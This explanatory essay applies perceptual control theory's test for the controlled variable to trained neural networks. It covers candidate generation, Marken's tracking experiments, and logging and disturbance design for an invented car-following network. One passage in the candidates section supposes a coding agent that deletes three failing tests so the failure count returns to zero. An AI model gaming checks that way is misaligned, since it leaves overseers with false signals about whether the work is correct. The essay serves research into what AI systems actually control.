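# Generating Candidate Controlled Variables for Trained Networks

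## What the test does and why it needs a proposed variable

The test for the controlled variable is a procedure for finding out what a system keeps steady. An experimenter picks a quantity, pushes it away from its current value, and watches whether the system's actions bring it back. William T. Powers, a control engineer, devised the procedure as part of perceptual control theory, which treats the behaviour of living things as the control of what they perceive. Psychologists who follow him have used it mostly on people doing simple tasks with a joystick or a pen.

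Almost no published work has applied the test to neural networks, the large mathematical functions that machine learning adjusts until they perform a task. The test is attractive because training leaves no written statement of what the finished network keeps steady, and an experiment might supply one. But the test can only check a quantity that somebody has already proposed. A quantity that has been proposed but not yet tested is a candidate, and all the candidates that a study compares make up its candidate set. Much depends on that set because of the way control works.

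### The control loop

A household thermostat is the standard example. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, uses one set to 70 °F. The thermostat's perception is its reading of the air temperature. It compares this reading with the setting, which is the reference value, and the difference is the error. The error turns the furnace up or down, which is the action. The heat changes the air temperature and therefore the reading, which closes the loop. Disturbances, such as cold weather and open windows, are outside changes that would move the temperature if the thermostat did nothing. Room temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near some value by acting against disturbances.

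All of this happens at once. The reading is affecting the heat while the heat is affecting the reading, so an account that goes round the loop one stage at a time gets the result wrong. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes a simplified loop as two equations that hold together:

$$q = O\,(r - p), \qquad p = I\,(F q + d)$$

Here $q$ is the action, $r$ the reference value, $p$ the perception and $d$ the disturbance. $O$ is the amount of action per unit of error, $F$ the effect of a unit of action on the controlled variable, and $I$ the conversion from the variable to the perception. Suppose the sensor is accurate, so that $I = 1$, and write $G$ for the product of $O$ and $F$. This $G$ is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the system opposes an error. Putting the first equation into the second gives

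$$p = \frac{G\,r + d}{1 + G}$$

A disturbance that would have moved the variable by $d$ moves it by only $d/(1+G)$, so when the loop gain $G$ is large, the perception stays close to the reference value. If a cold front would cool an unheated room by 10 degrees and the loop gain is 19, the room cools by half a degree. This assumes a heater whose output grows with the error, whereas most real thermostats switch a furnace on and off. The formula gives the state after the loop has settled. Settling takes time, so a fast disturbance can move the variable even if the loop would cancel a slow one almost completely.

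The equations also explain why control is hard to spot. The action has to be roughly equal and opposite to the disturbance, so an observer finds a strong relation between the action and outside events, and can easily overlook the controlled variable because it barely changes. Marken describes a tracking experiment by Powers in which people moved a handle to keep a cursor on a target while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor around. Handle movements correlated at about −0.99 with the disturbance and close to zero with the visible cursor.

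That strong correlation is evidence that the disturbance affects something under control, but it doesn't identify the controlled variable. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, come close to recommending that the variable be read off the correlation when they describe the same kind of experiment. This shortcut does little harm in a tracking task, where the computer disturbs little besides the cursor, but it can mislead elsewhere. Marken points out that a thermostat's furnace gives less heat when somebody puts a heater near the sensor, but that the same relation would appear in a system that was controlling humidity. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a furnace that ran to hold humidity constant would also cut back.

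### The steps of the test

The test therefore looks for an effect that fails to appear. The accounts in Marken and in Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, a chapter that closely follows Powers, fit together into this order:

1. Propose a candidate, with the value at which the system seems to hold it.
2. Work out what a particular disturbance would do to the candidate if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance, slowly enough for the system to act against it.
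4. Compare the observed effect with the expected one. The observed effect divided by the expected effect is the remaining effect: near 0 suggests control, near 1 suggests none. In the simple loop above it equals $1/(1+G)$, or 0.05 for the room with a loop gain of 19. (Where a disturbance varies all the time, experimenters compare variances instead.)
5. Check that the system can sense the candidate. If the experimenter blocks the sensing, control should get much worse.
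6. Check that the system's actions do the cancelling. If the experimenter holds the actions still, the expected effect should come back.
7. If the candidate fails, drop or revise it and start again. If it passes, repeat with other disturbances, and accept it provisionally when they too have little effect.

Marken illustrates the test with the idea that a beaver builds its dam to keep the noise of running water at zero. The experimenter plays the sound of water through a loudspeaker near the dam. If the noise at the beaver's ears goes up and stays up, the idea is wrong. If the beaver piles material round the loudspeaker until the noise is gone, the idea may be right. Marken adds that nobody has run the test systematically on dam building, although observations suggest that beavers might control the noise along with other things.

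In Runkel's rubber-band game, two players knot two identical rubber bands together, and each hooks a finger through one end. One player, the Controller, has to keep the knot over a mark on the table. The other, the Experimenter, moves their end smoothly and not too fast. The candidate controlled variable is the distance between the knot and the mark, with a reference value of zero.

To find the expected effect, the Controller keeps still while the Experimenter pulls her end back six inches. The knot moves half as far as her hand, three inches. Runkel notes that the Controller could instead hook his end over a dowel for this step. Then the Controller goes back to his task, the Experimenter makes the same pull, and the knot barely moves. If it shifted by an eighth of an inch, the remaining effect would be about 0.04 of the expected one. The sensing check uses a piece of cardboard. Hiding the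 Experimenter's hand should make no difference, while hiding the knot and the mark should make control much worse. Runkel reports that computer versions of the task support this.

Two variations show how carefully the candidate must be defined. In one, Runkel has the Controller move the knot slowly in a circle around the mark. The knot is no longer steady, but control continues because the reference value itself is moving. In the other, the Experimenter slides the paper that bears the mark. While the paper is still, "the knot's position on the table" and "the knot's position relative to the mark" are practically the same candidate. Once the paper moves, the two differ, and the Controller maintains the knot's position relative to the mark.

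In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) fitted a computer model to a video of the game played on a whiteboard. The model missed the volunteer's pen movements by 7% of their range when the reference was set exactly on the dot, but by only 3% when it was set a little to one side. From where the volunteer stood, a knot slightly off the dot looked as if it were on it. So the obvious candidate was slightly wrong, even though there was a written instruction.

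### The coin game

The Experimenter knows the candidate variable from the start in the rubber-band game, but not in the coin game, which Runkel describes in the same chapter.

The Controller lays four coins on a table in a pattern he chooses and writes down its rule out of the Experimenter's sight. The rule might be that all four coins lie in a straight line, that three form a cluster with the fourth apart, or that the line through one pair crosses the line through the other. The Experimenter can discover the rule only by moving one or more coins, without discussing it. If the new layout breaks the rule, the Controller must repair it by pushing the coin back or moving it somewhere else that satisfies the rule. If the layout still satisfies the rule, he waits or says "no error". They continue until the Experimenter is certain that she can make three moves that he will correct and three that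 he will let stand. If her six predictions are right, they compare her description with what he wrote.

According to Runkel, the Experimenter typically starts out fairly confident of provoking a correction and is surprised to hear "no error". Players later become sure of the rule, but often learn that it was something very different. They might settle on a geometric figure, for example, while the Controller is keeping the coins in order of date or size, or alphabetically by name. Runkel gives no counts, so this comes from experience playing and teaching the game, not from a measured error rate. It fits what Willett and colleagues found with the rubber bands, where none of the roughly one hundred viewers in their first study worked out from a video what the volunteer was doing.

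The Experimenter has to come up with the possible rules herself. The Controller's replies can rule out some of her ideas, but they don't add new ones. A player who never thinks of the coins' dates can move the coins around all afternoon without proposing an order by date.

A constructed game illustrates the difficulty. The coins lie in a row, from left to right a 1985 dime, a 1992 nickel, a 2001 penny and a 2010 quarter, and the Controller has written down "alphabetical order". The Experimenter first suspects a straight line and pushes the nickel up an inch, then suspects equal spacing and moves the quarter far to the right. The Controller reports no error either time. When she swaps the dime and the penny, he swaps them back. She now knows that order matters, notices the dates, and proposes "oldest to newest". She makes three more swaps, which he corrects, and three moves that preserve the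 order, which he lets stand. She has now met the condition for ending the game even though her rule is wrong.

Rearranging those four coins could not have shown her this, because their alphabetical order is also their date order. She would have had to try something she didn't usually do, such as replacing the 1985 dime with one from 2015 and seeing that he left it alone. But she could have thought of that only if she had considered alphabetical order as an alternative, or had doubted her own idea enough to test it another way.

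Some disagreements at the end of the game are harmless. For example, the Controller may have written "large to small" where the Experimenter says "a string of drops of water". If two descriptions lead to the same reply to every possible move, they are the same candidate in different words. Date order and alphabetical order lead to the same replies only with those four coins.

### What a failure settles and what a pass leaves open

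According to Runkel, a disturbance that has almost no effect on the knot is good evidence of control but "not infallible" as proof, since simpler explanations may account for it. He calls the test "infallible in the other direction", because the experimenter has ruled control out if the knot moves exactly as far as physics predicts without a control system.

The second half needs a qualification. He tells the Experimenter to move slowly because nobody can hold the knot against movements faster than their reaction time. A large remaining effect therefore rules out control only under the conditions of that trial, since a controlled variable will look uncontrolled if the disturbance is too quick or too strong for the system's actions to match. If the disturbance is gentle and the remaining effect is still near 1, the rejection is very firm. A middle value such as 0.4 is ambiguous, because the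 system may control the candidate weakly or slowly, or it may control another variable that is only loosely tied to the candidate.

A candidate can pass the test without being the controlled variable, for two reasons. First, the knot may stay put because it has snagged on something. The check on the system's actions catches this, since a snagged knot would stay put even with the Controller's hand at rest. Second, the system may control a different quantity and keep the candidate stable as a side effect, as in the coin game. The checks on sensing and action catch this only sometimes. Covering the dates with tape would have exposed the Experimenter's mistake, because the Controller would have kept correcting the order without seeing them. But blocking what the system senses can't distinguish two candidates that depend on the same sensed quantities, such as "in a straight line" and "evenly spaced".

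Marken therefore lets the experimenter conclude only "tentatively" that a variable is under control, after all the disturbances that should affect it have had little or no effect. When experimental manipulation alone cannot identify the controlled variable, Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, uses computer simulations. The researcher builds a model for each candidate and sees which behaves most like the subject. This has helped researchers choose among candidates in the long dispute over what fielders control when they run to catch a fly ball, but they still need a list of candidates to model.

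### Trained networks and a driving example

Runkel notes that the test needs no talking and will work with "any sort of creature". Its logic does not require a living subject, and a network that acts in a simulator is in some respects easy to test. Mansell and Carey ask for surroundings relevant to the subject's purposes, disturbances that the experimenter can apply or at least measure, and measurements that do not disturb the subject. A simulator can provide all of these. It also lets the investigator rerun the same situation with the network's actions frozen, which serves the same purpose as Runkel's dowel.

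In machine learning, the policy is the part of a trained network that chooses actions. At each moment it takes in the current readings and outputs an action, such as how hard to brake. In a heating system's control loop, it would sit between the sensor and the furnace.

The reward is a number that the training program computes to score what happened after each action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. After training, the network can run without any reward.

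The value head, also called the critic, is an output trained to predict future reward from the present situation. The training program uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value head does not choose actions.

Activations are the numbers the network's internal units produce while it processes an input. They change as the input changes. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training stops.

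The network and experiments in this example are invented. Engineers train a network in simulation to follow another car along a flat, straight road. Its readings include the gap to the car ahead and its own speed, and it sets its acceleration. The trained network controls time headway, which is the gap divided by its own speed, at a reference value of 2 seconds. It therefore drives 20 m behind the other car at 10 m/s and 40 m behind at 20 m/s. Time headway is a valid controlled variable even though no single reading measures it. Marken gives a similar example, the taste of lemonade, which is a combination of sugar, acid, oils and water and corresponds to no single thing in the glass.

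An investigator who knows none of this wants to find out what the network controls. She watches it follow a car travelling at 10 m/s, sees that the gap stays at 20 m, and proposes the gap as her candidate, with a reference value of 20 m. As a disturbance, she has the simulator move the lead car 5 m forward. She must also decide what "doing nothing" means for a moving car. She takes it to mean holding a speed of 10 m/s, which would keep the gap at 25 m.

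The network speeds up instead. Suppose that its control of headway is perfect and the car responds instantly, so that its speed in metres per second is always half the gap in metres. Then the gap $g$ shrinks at a rate of $g/2 - 10$, and after $t$ seconds it is

$$g = 20 + 5e^{-t/2}$$

Two seconds after the shift, the gap is still 1.8 m too long. After ten seconds it is about 3 cm too long, compared with an expected 5 m, so the remaining effect is 0.007. When she blanks the gap reading, the car no longer closes up after a shift. When she freezes the speed at 10 m/s, the gap stays at 25 m. Her candidate is wrong even though it has passed the comparison and both checks.

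The same recording contains the data needed to correct this. If she divided the gap by the speed at each moment, she would find that the result, the time headway, stayed at 2 seconds throughout the recovery, while the gap took several seconds to return. But she has no reason to do that division until time headway is on her list of candidate variables.

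## Stating a candidate precisely, and how many there could be

The investigator can list time headway as a candidate only if she states it as a formula. She couldn't work out from "it keeps a safe distance" which number to watch or how far a disturbance should move it. Marken requires any hypothesis to define the variable exactly enough for the researcher to predict how a disturbance would affect it if the system weren't controlling it.

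Researchers can start with a less precise idea. According to Marken, first ideas come from everyday names for behaviour and from earlier studies, and the researcher then refines them by looking at the situation from the system's perspective. So "safety" is a reasonable first idea for a network that follows another car, but it isn't precise enough to be a candidate yet.

### What a candidate has to specify

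Suppose the network's car is 20 m behind the lead car, both are doing 10 m/s, and the lead car drops to 8 m/s. At that instant the gap is still 20 m and the time headway is still 2 seconds, but the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) has fallen from infinity to 10 seconds. Whether the investigator has disturbed safety greatly or not yet at all depends on which of these quantities she means by it, and she can't calculate a remaining effect until she chooses one.

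Powers (1992), in *Thread on levels of perception*, a set of posts to a mailing list on control theory, points out that "controlling a dog" can refer to several variables. The owner doesn't control the dog's species or the length of its tail. A chain controls how far the dog can roam, the commands "stay" and "follow" control its walking speed, and "heel" controls its path. Powers's rule of thumb is that you have isolated a single variable when it can change only in how much of it is present. "Safety" fails this test because a car can become safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

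A testable candidate therefore needs a formula, a reference value or range, a time scale, and at least one disturbance with a predicted effect.

The formula must use quantities that the investigator can measure. In Marken's example, Romeo's distance from Juliet is a function of their locations. The system must also be able to sense those quantities, or something that varies with them, and to affect the formula's result. In a passage quoted in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, Mansell and Huddy ask the experimenter to establish what information reaches the participant and what means of control the participant has.

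The reference determines what counts as a disturbance. In the beaver example the reference is silence, so any sound of water is a disturbance. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments from 1983 in which beavers piled mud on a loudspeaker playing that sound. If beavers tolerated a trickle, though, a quiet loudspeaker would have provoked no response, and an experimenter who had written down a reference of zero might have dropped a good candidate. For many systems a range, such as "at least 2 seconds", will be more realistic than a single value.

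The time scale covers how the investigator averages the quantity and how long she waits for a correction. In the driving example, the gap passed the test ten seconds after the lead car's shift, but after two seconds the remaining effect was 0.37, which would have looked like weak control. Delays inside the system matter too. When Powers and colleagues fitted a model to a person tracking a target on a screen, the model's error was 3.6% of the target's range with a delay of about 133 milliseconds and 6% with no delay.

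The last part is the disturbance and the expected size of its effect. Here are three complete candidates, all invented for illustration and not tested in experiments. Two of them concern a coding agent, a program in which a language model works on software by editing files and running commands.

| Candidate | Formula | Reference | Time scale | Disturbance, and its effect if the system did nothing |
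|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway (driving network) | Gap ÷ own speed | 2 s | Value at each moment, correction almost at once | Move the lead car 5 m forward at 10 m/s: rises to 2.5 s |
| Failing tests (coding agent) | Number of the project's automatic checks that fail | 0 | Count after each edit, correction within 20 steps | Break a function that three passing tests depend on: rises from 0 to 3 |
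| Free disk space (coding agent) | Gigabytes free on the agent's machine | At least 2 GB | One reading a minute, correction within 10 minutes | Write 5 GB of junk files to a disk with 6 GB free: falls to 1 GB |

Even "number of failing tests" can give a different result from a similar candidate, such as "number of passing tests". Suppose the project has 40 passing tests, the experimenter breaks the function so that three fail, and the agent deletes those three. The number of failing tests returns to 0, so that candidate has a remaining effect of 0. The number of passing tests fell from 40 to 37 and stays there, so that candidate has a remaining effect of 1. If the agent had repaired the function instead, both candidates would have had a remaining effect of 0.

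### Counting the possibilities

If the investigator can't be sure of thinking of the right formula, she could have a program write out all the formulas of some simple kind. Suppose the simulator logs 20 quantities, such as the gap, both cars' speeds and the braking force. That gives 20 candidates consisting of one quantity each. There are 190 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the two members of each pair gives 760 more. There are 1,140 sets of three. Combining the first two quantities by one of the four operations, and the result with the third by one of the four, gives 16 formulas for each set, or 18,240. She might then take every formula over five time windows, for instance the current value and the averages over 1 second, 5 seconds, 30 seconds and the whole run:

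$$(20 + 190 \times 4 + 1{,}140 \times 16) \times 5 = 19{,}020 \times 5 = 95{,}100$$

Time headway is in there, among the 760 pairs, without anybody having had to think of it.

The count is low even for formulas this simple, because it takes each set of three in one fixed order. It includes $(a + b) \times c$ but not $(a + c) \times b$. Allowing every order and grouping gives 38 formulas per set instead of 16, and 220,500 in total. This total counts a formula, its negative and its reciprocal as one, because a system that holds one of them steady holds the others steady too. The count also leaves out weights, which make the number of possible formulas unlimited. For example, a network that keeps a gap of 5 m plus the distance it covers in two seconds is holding "gap minus twice the speed" at 5 m, and the 2 could have been 1.9 or 2.3.

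A program can evaluate all 95,100 formulas on the same recording, so computing time isn't the obstacle. But if each useless candidate had even a 1% chance of passing, about 950 of them would pass.

A system can control far fewer quantities at once than an investigator can propose. Powers discusses a system with nine basic sensor signals, which it could combine into "jillions" of different weighted sums. It could hold only nine of those sums at independently chosen values at once, because doing so amounts to solving nine equations in nine unknowns. The number of separate actions sets a similar limit. The driving network sets only its acceleration, so it can hold only one quantity at a freely chosen value at any moment. Once it fixes its headway, for example, the speed of the car ahead determines the gap.

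Powers and colleagues describe a computer demonstration of this with people. A red ball drifts from side to side, changes between tall and squat, and tilts up and down. Three nearly unrelated disturbances cause these changes, and a single slider affects all three aspects equally. The participant chooses one aspect to hold steady for a minute, and the program then works out from correlations which one it was. Powers and colleagues call the program "almost never wrong" but give no error rate. The program's task is also much easier than the investigator's, because it chooses from three candidates that its author built in.

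### Powers's levels as a checklist of forms

Every formula in the count is arithmetic on logged numbers. Some things that a system might keep steady, such as the order in which it does jobs, are hard to express this way. Powers proposed that people control eleven types of perception, arranged in levels, with each type built from the ones below it. His theory was about people, but it can also serve as a checklist of forms to consider for a network. The candidates in the right-hand column are invented.

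| Level | What Powers means by it | A candidate of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strongly a single sensor responds | The gap reading alone |
| Sensation | A weighted sum of intensities, such as a colour | Gap minus twice the speed |
| Configuration | A static pattern, such as a face or a chord | How centrally the car sits between the cars ahead and behind |
| Transition | A rate of change, or a path between configurations | Closing speed |
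| Event | A stretch of change that we perceive as one thing, such as a jump | Hard-braking episodes per minute |
| Relationship | On, beside, before, after | Share of time spent behind the other car and not beside it |
| Category | Different things perceived as the same kind | Number of open warnings of any type |
| Sequence | A fixed order without choices, such as a recipe | Share of edits that the agent follows with a test run |
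| Program | A network of choices | How often the agent undoes an edit if tests fail and goes on if they pass |
| Principle | A generalisation that many programs can exemplify | Share of actions that the agent could reverse |
| System concept | An entity made up of principles, such as physics or the self | No obvious measure |

The checklist is most useful for the forms in the middle of the table. An investigator working from a log of sensor readings will readily propose intensities and rates of change but could easily miss sequences. Forms towards the bottom are hard to turn into numbers, so an investigator has to define a candidate such as "acts responsibly" in terms of something countable before testing it.

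Powers also says that to control a variable at one level, a system must vary the target values of variables at lower levels. If the investigator finds that the network holds the gap at 20 m on one run and 40 m on another, the network may be adjusting the gap to control a higher-level variable, which the investigator could look for next.

Powers arrived at the levels by examining his own experience. He would take something he perceived, such as one object being "on" another, and ask what it consisted of apart from smaller things of the same type. "On" requires distinct objects and more than momentary contact, so he placed transitions and events between configurations and relationships. He admitted that this was a private analysis, which could become public only if others independently reached the same one, and that very few had tried. He could say how a brain might compute the first two levels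 but not the rest, and he suspected that a level might be missing near "category". In 2011, after more than fifty years of revision, Powers and colleagues still described the levels as tentative.

The experimental evidence covers only some of them. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, had 16 students watch an object that jumped around a ring of positions on a screen. The object was a circle or a square, it moved clockwise or anticlockwise, and its size changed in the order small, medium, large or small, large, medium. At random moments the program switched one of these aspects to its opposite, and pressing the mouse button switched it back. On each trial the student had to keep one aspect in a given state, such as "clockwise". The animation ran at 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds per frame, and the score was the share of time the aspect stayed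 in the right state.

The researchers excluded two students who scored below chance on several trials. At the fastest rate, the remaining 14 controlled shape better than direction, and direction better than sequence. Control of direction improved as the animation slowed to 100 and then 200 milliseconds, but control of sequence improved significantly only at 450. Powers places the three levels in the same order. The action was always the same button press, so the delay can't come from producing it. Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, draws a similar conclusion from the speed limits on trilled notes, speech sounds and typed letters.

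One objection is that a person needs to see more frames to recognise a sequence than to recognise a shape. Marken and colleagues reply that a single changed frame reveals the switch in all three cases. But any theory in which complicated patterns take longer to recognise would predict the same order, and the study covers only three of the eleven levels. In 2021 Marken still described the broader check as a research programme, which would collect the variables that organisms control, sort them into types, and see whether the types match Powers's. The experiment does support a more modest conclusion, that disturbances may have to be slower when the candidate is a sequence than when it is a single reading.

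Psychologist Andrew Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, objects that the theory gives "no guide to discovery". In his example, people move their hands to turn two flags, either symmetrically or half a turn out of step. As they speed up, people who started out of step often slip into symmetry. Marken's model of the task controlled the angle between the flags, and he acknowledged that it didn't explain the slip. Wilson thinks this is because the model controls the wrong variable, and that people perceive the relative direction of the two movements instead.

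In the comments under the review, one defender replied that the eleven levels do specify the information that people control. Marken added that the theory gives clear guidance on looking for controlled variables, and challenged Wilson to show that his preferred model could reproduce the rest of the results. They didn't settle the dispute, but Wilson has a point about listing candidates. The checklist includes "relationship", which covers both the angle between the flags and their relative direction, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

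### Marken's distance-and-angle experiment

Marken has studied what happens when two candidates differ by this little. His task was simple tracking. A target moved up and down a screen at random, and the participant moved a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The cursor also moved only up and down, some way to the side of the target. Most tracking research assumes that people in this position control the vertical distance between target and cursor, with a reference of zero. Marken's rival candidate was the angle of the line joining the two. With $t$ for the height of the target, $c$ for the height of the cursor and $s$ for the horizontal separation, the candidates are

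$$p_1 = k\,(t - c), \qquad p_2 = \arctan\frac{t - c}{s}$$

where $k$ is a constant. (The second formula needs some separation. At exactly zero, any vertical offset makes an angle of 90 degrees.)

The usual form of the test can't separate these two quantities, because target movements disturb both and bringing the cursor level with the target corrects both. Changing the separation affects only the angle, but the participant can't cancel that change because the mouse doesn't move the cursor sideways. So Marken simulated two control loops, identical except for the quantity they controlled. He adjusted each loop's gain and slowing factor to match each participant as closely as possible. He ran both loops on the same target movements and separations that the participants had faced and compared the results.

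Two people took part, R.M. (presumably Marken himself) and M.T. After practice, each did ten one-minute trials in random order, one with an easy and one with a difficult target movement at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels (20 cm). Marken scored control by dividing the variance of $t - c$ by the variance of the target's position, which is the variance $t - c$ would have had if the cursor had not moved. He then took the negative logarithm, so better control gave a higher score.

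Both people controlled less well as the separation grew, and so did the angle controller. The distance controller performed almost equally well at every separation. The squared correlation (R²) between human and simulated scores, averaged over the two people, was .99 for the angle controller and .51 for the distance controller.

The angle controller gets worse because the separation is part of its formula. When the error is small, the angle is roughly $(t - c)/s$, so doubling the separation $s$ halves the perceived error and therefore the loop gain. With invented numbers, a loop gain of 20 at 245 pixels would fall to 5 at 980 pixels, and the fraction of a disturbance's effect that remains would rise from about 0.05 to 0.17.

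The .99 correlation slightly overstates how well the angle controller matches the people. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them, and the simulated controller did much better than the people at every separation. Marken closed this difference with one fitted parameter, by adding random noise to the controller's output amounting to 3% of the output range.

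The distance controller could also be made to fit if people control distance but see it less accurately when the cursor is far to the side. Marken gave the distance controller a band around the current value within which it didn't register changes, and let the band widen with separation. With four fitted parameters for the width of the band, it matched the overall human scores as well as the noisy angle controller did. The case for angle then rested on its needing one extra parameter instead of four, and on its explaining the decline, whereas nothing in the distance controller explained why the band should widen.

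Marken then compared the movements, measuring how far each simulated cursor strayed from the human one over a trial. The angle controller was closer at every separation, with the largest advantage at wide separations, and the difference was statistically significant for both people. Judging from the traces, this was probably because the human cursor wandered more around the target as the separation grew, and so did the angle controller's. At each separation, the patched distance controller's cursor stayed a constant distance from the target, and this distance grew with the separation, so its error matched the human's in size but not in pattern.

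The result is strong evidence against plain distance, which almost anyone would have proposed first and which the task instructions seemed to specify. But two practised participants are a small sample, and angle has outperformed only one other candidate, so a third formula might do better still. Angle differs from distance by little more than a division by $s$. If $t$, $c$ and $s$ were among the 20 logged quantities, $(t - c)/s$ would be one of the 18,240 combinations of three. An investigator who had logged only $t$ and $c$ couldn't have written it down. If she had logged $s$ but kept it the same on every trial, the two candidates would have been almost exactly proportional, and more trials of the same kind would not have helped her choose between them.

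## Recording runs from which candidates can be drawn

Marken could distinguish distance from angle only because the separation between target and cursor changed from trial to trial. Drawing candidates from recordings of a trained network likewise depends on what varied during the recording. Recordings of ordinary successful runs are the easiest to get, but they are poor material because successful control removes most of the variation an investigator needs.

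### How control shrinks the data

In the simple loop, with the reference value fixed, control reduces a disturbance's effect from $d$ to $d/(1+G)$, or 5% of $d$ at a loop gain of 19. Many methods of analysis work with variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and there the reduction is squared:

$$\frac{\text{variance with control}}{\text{variance without control}} = \frac{1}{(1+G)^2} = \frac{1}{400} = 0.25\%$$

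The action cancels the other 95% of the disturbance, so the action's effect has about 90% of the disturbance's variance, which is 361 times the variance of the controlled variable.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify a recording, finds the combinations of quantities that vary most. If it were given the disturbance, the action's effect and the controlled variable in the same units, it would return a combination made up almost entirely of the first two. Rescaling every quantity to the same spread avoids this, but it also gives a sensor's noise the same weight as a real movement.

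Correlation with the actions is no safer a guide. In the bare equations, the remaining 5% is an exact scaled-down copy of the disturbance and correlates perfectly with the action. In real controllers, noise can swamp this copy, and many controllers integrate, meaning that their action keeps growing for as long as any error remains. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integrating controller for 1,000 seconds against a slowly varying disturbance. The action's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, and with the controlled variable it was 0.002. A longer recording wouldn't have helped, because the error in such a controller sets the action's rate of change, and Kennaway proves that under mild conditions a bounded quantity has zero long-run correlation with its own rate of change.

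People who tracked a single cursor showed the same pattern. Powers's *Living Control Systems* describes a task with four cursors, each moving up and down under its own random disturbance. One handle affected all four equally, pushing two up as it pushed the other two down, and the subject chose one cursor to hold steady. The handle's correlation with that cursor was normally below 0.1, while its correlation with the uncontrolled cursors ranged from 0 to 0.8. An analyst who picked the cursor that moved most closely with the handle would often have picked the wrong one. Marken repeated the same disturbance on two trials of a similar task. The handle movements were nearly identical but the cursor movements were not, which suggests that the cursor's remaining movement was mostly noise.

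### Whether the activations hide it too

This arithmetic describes quantities in the world and doesn't carry over directly to the inside of the network. With a loop gain of 19, something in the loop turns a small error into an action whose effect is nineteen times as large. If the network does the amplifying, the error may be large in its later activations even though it is tiny on the road. Or the network may never compute the error as a single number. We would therefore need an experiment to find out whether principal component analysis, clustering or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary) would miss the controlled variable.

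*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann added more easy features. With three of them, the hard feature dropped to the fifth principal component, and with four to the sixth, where it was difficult to see in the clusters without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that variance alone misses much of the information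 of interest. It adds that principal component analysis did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, in recent benchmarks of concept detection and steering.

But these networks were classifiers with no feedback loop. The hard feature accounted for little variance because it was complex and the network learned it late, not because the network was cancelling changes in it. So the experiments show that a network can rely on a feature that accounts for little variance, but they leave open whether controlled variables are such features. Searching for the lowest-variance directions instead wouldn't work either, because many of them are noise, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. A direct experiment would start with a network whose controlled variable the test had already established, record the network's activity with and without disturbances, and check which methods recovered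 the variable from which recordings.

### What to log

Until somebody runs that experiment, the sensible course is to log broadly. The right-hand column applies the list to the invented driving network.

| Log at every step | What it is | In the driving example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything the simulator tracks, including when and how the investigator intervened | Both cars' positions and speeds, the time and size of each push |
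| Observations | The readings exactly as the network received them | Gap and own speed, with any sensor noise |
| Actions | What the network requested and what actually happened | Requested and achieved acceleration |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network | Output of each internal layer |
| Value output | The value head's prediction of future reward | One number per step |
| Reward by component | Each term before the program adds them up | Separate terms for progress, spacing and smoothness |

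A researcher needs the state to calculate candidates and the observations to check that the network could have sensed them. She can save space by recomputing activations later from the saved weights and logged observations, although for a network with memory this requires every observation from the start of the run. She should also ask for a copy of the value head, which may be deleted because the network can drive without it.

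Small logging errors matter more here than in most data because a controlled variable is often a small difference between large quantities. Kennaway simulated a case in which the controlled variable was exactly the sum of the action and the disturbance. When the experimenter could measure only 90% of the disturbance's variance, the sum of the action and the measured part had a correlation of 0.13 with the true controlled variable. If the driving network keeps "gap minus twice the speed" within 10 cm of zero, the value computed from a log that rounds the gap to the nearest metre will be mostly rounding error.

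The logging rate also matters. The invented network corrects a 5 m shift to within 3 cm in ten seconds, so a log with one entry every ten seconds would miss the correction. Beyond a certain rate, though, faster logging adds nothing. Kennaway's runs had a million time steps each, but neighbouring steps were so alike that chance correlations between unrelated signals were as large as those expected from about 1,900 independent samples.

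### Varying the start and pushing mid-run

If the lead car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the network starts 20 m behind it at the same speed, every logged number stays constant. All 95,100 formulas from the earlier count are then perfectly steady. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, analysed this situation for several models of how one car follows another. In one of them, a common model of adaptive cruise control, the acceleration is

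$$a = k_1\,(g - \tau v) + k_2\,(u - v)$$

where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the car's own speed, $u$ the lead car's speed, $\tau$ the reference headway, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects the headway and the speed difference. If the car starts settled behind a lead car at constant speed, the recording reveals $\tau$ but neither $k_1$ nor $k_2$. Letting the lead car's speed change steadily is generally enough to reveal them.

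There is an exception, and it applies to a very good driver. Writing $e = g - \tau v$ for the headway error, the model gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = (1 - \tau k_2)(u - v) - \tau k_1 e$$

If $k_2 = 1/\tau$, the first term vanishes. A car that starts with no error then never develops one, whatever the lead car does, so $k_1$ has no effect. The recording would show a steady headway but no corrections to it. The investigator therefore also needs runs that start at the wrong headway, and runs in which she moves the lead car suddenly. Wang and colleagues had an easier task, since they knew the form of the model and only had to estimate its parameters. Even so, once they allowed for moderate measurement error, they could not find unique parameter values for any of their four models in the set-up they tried.

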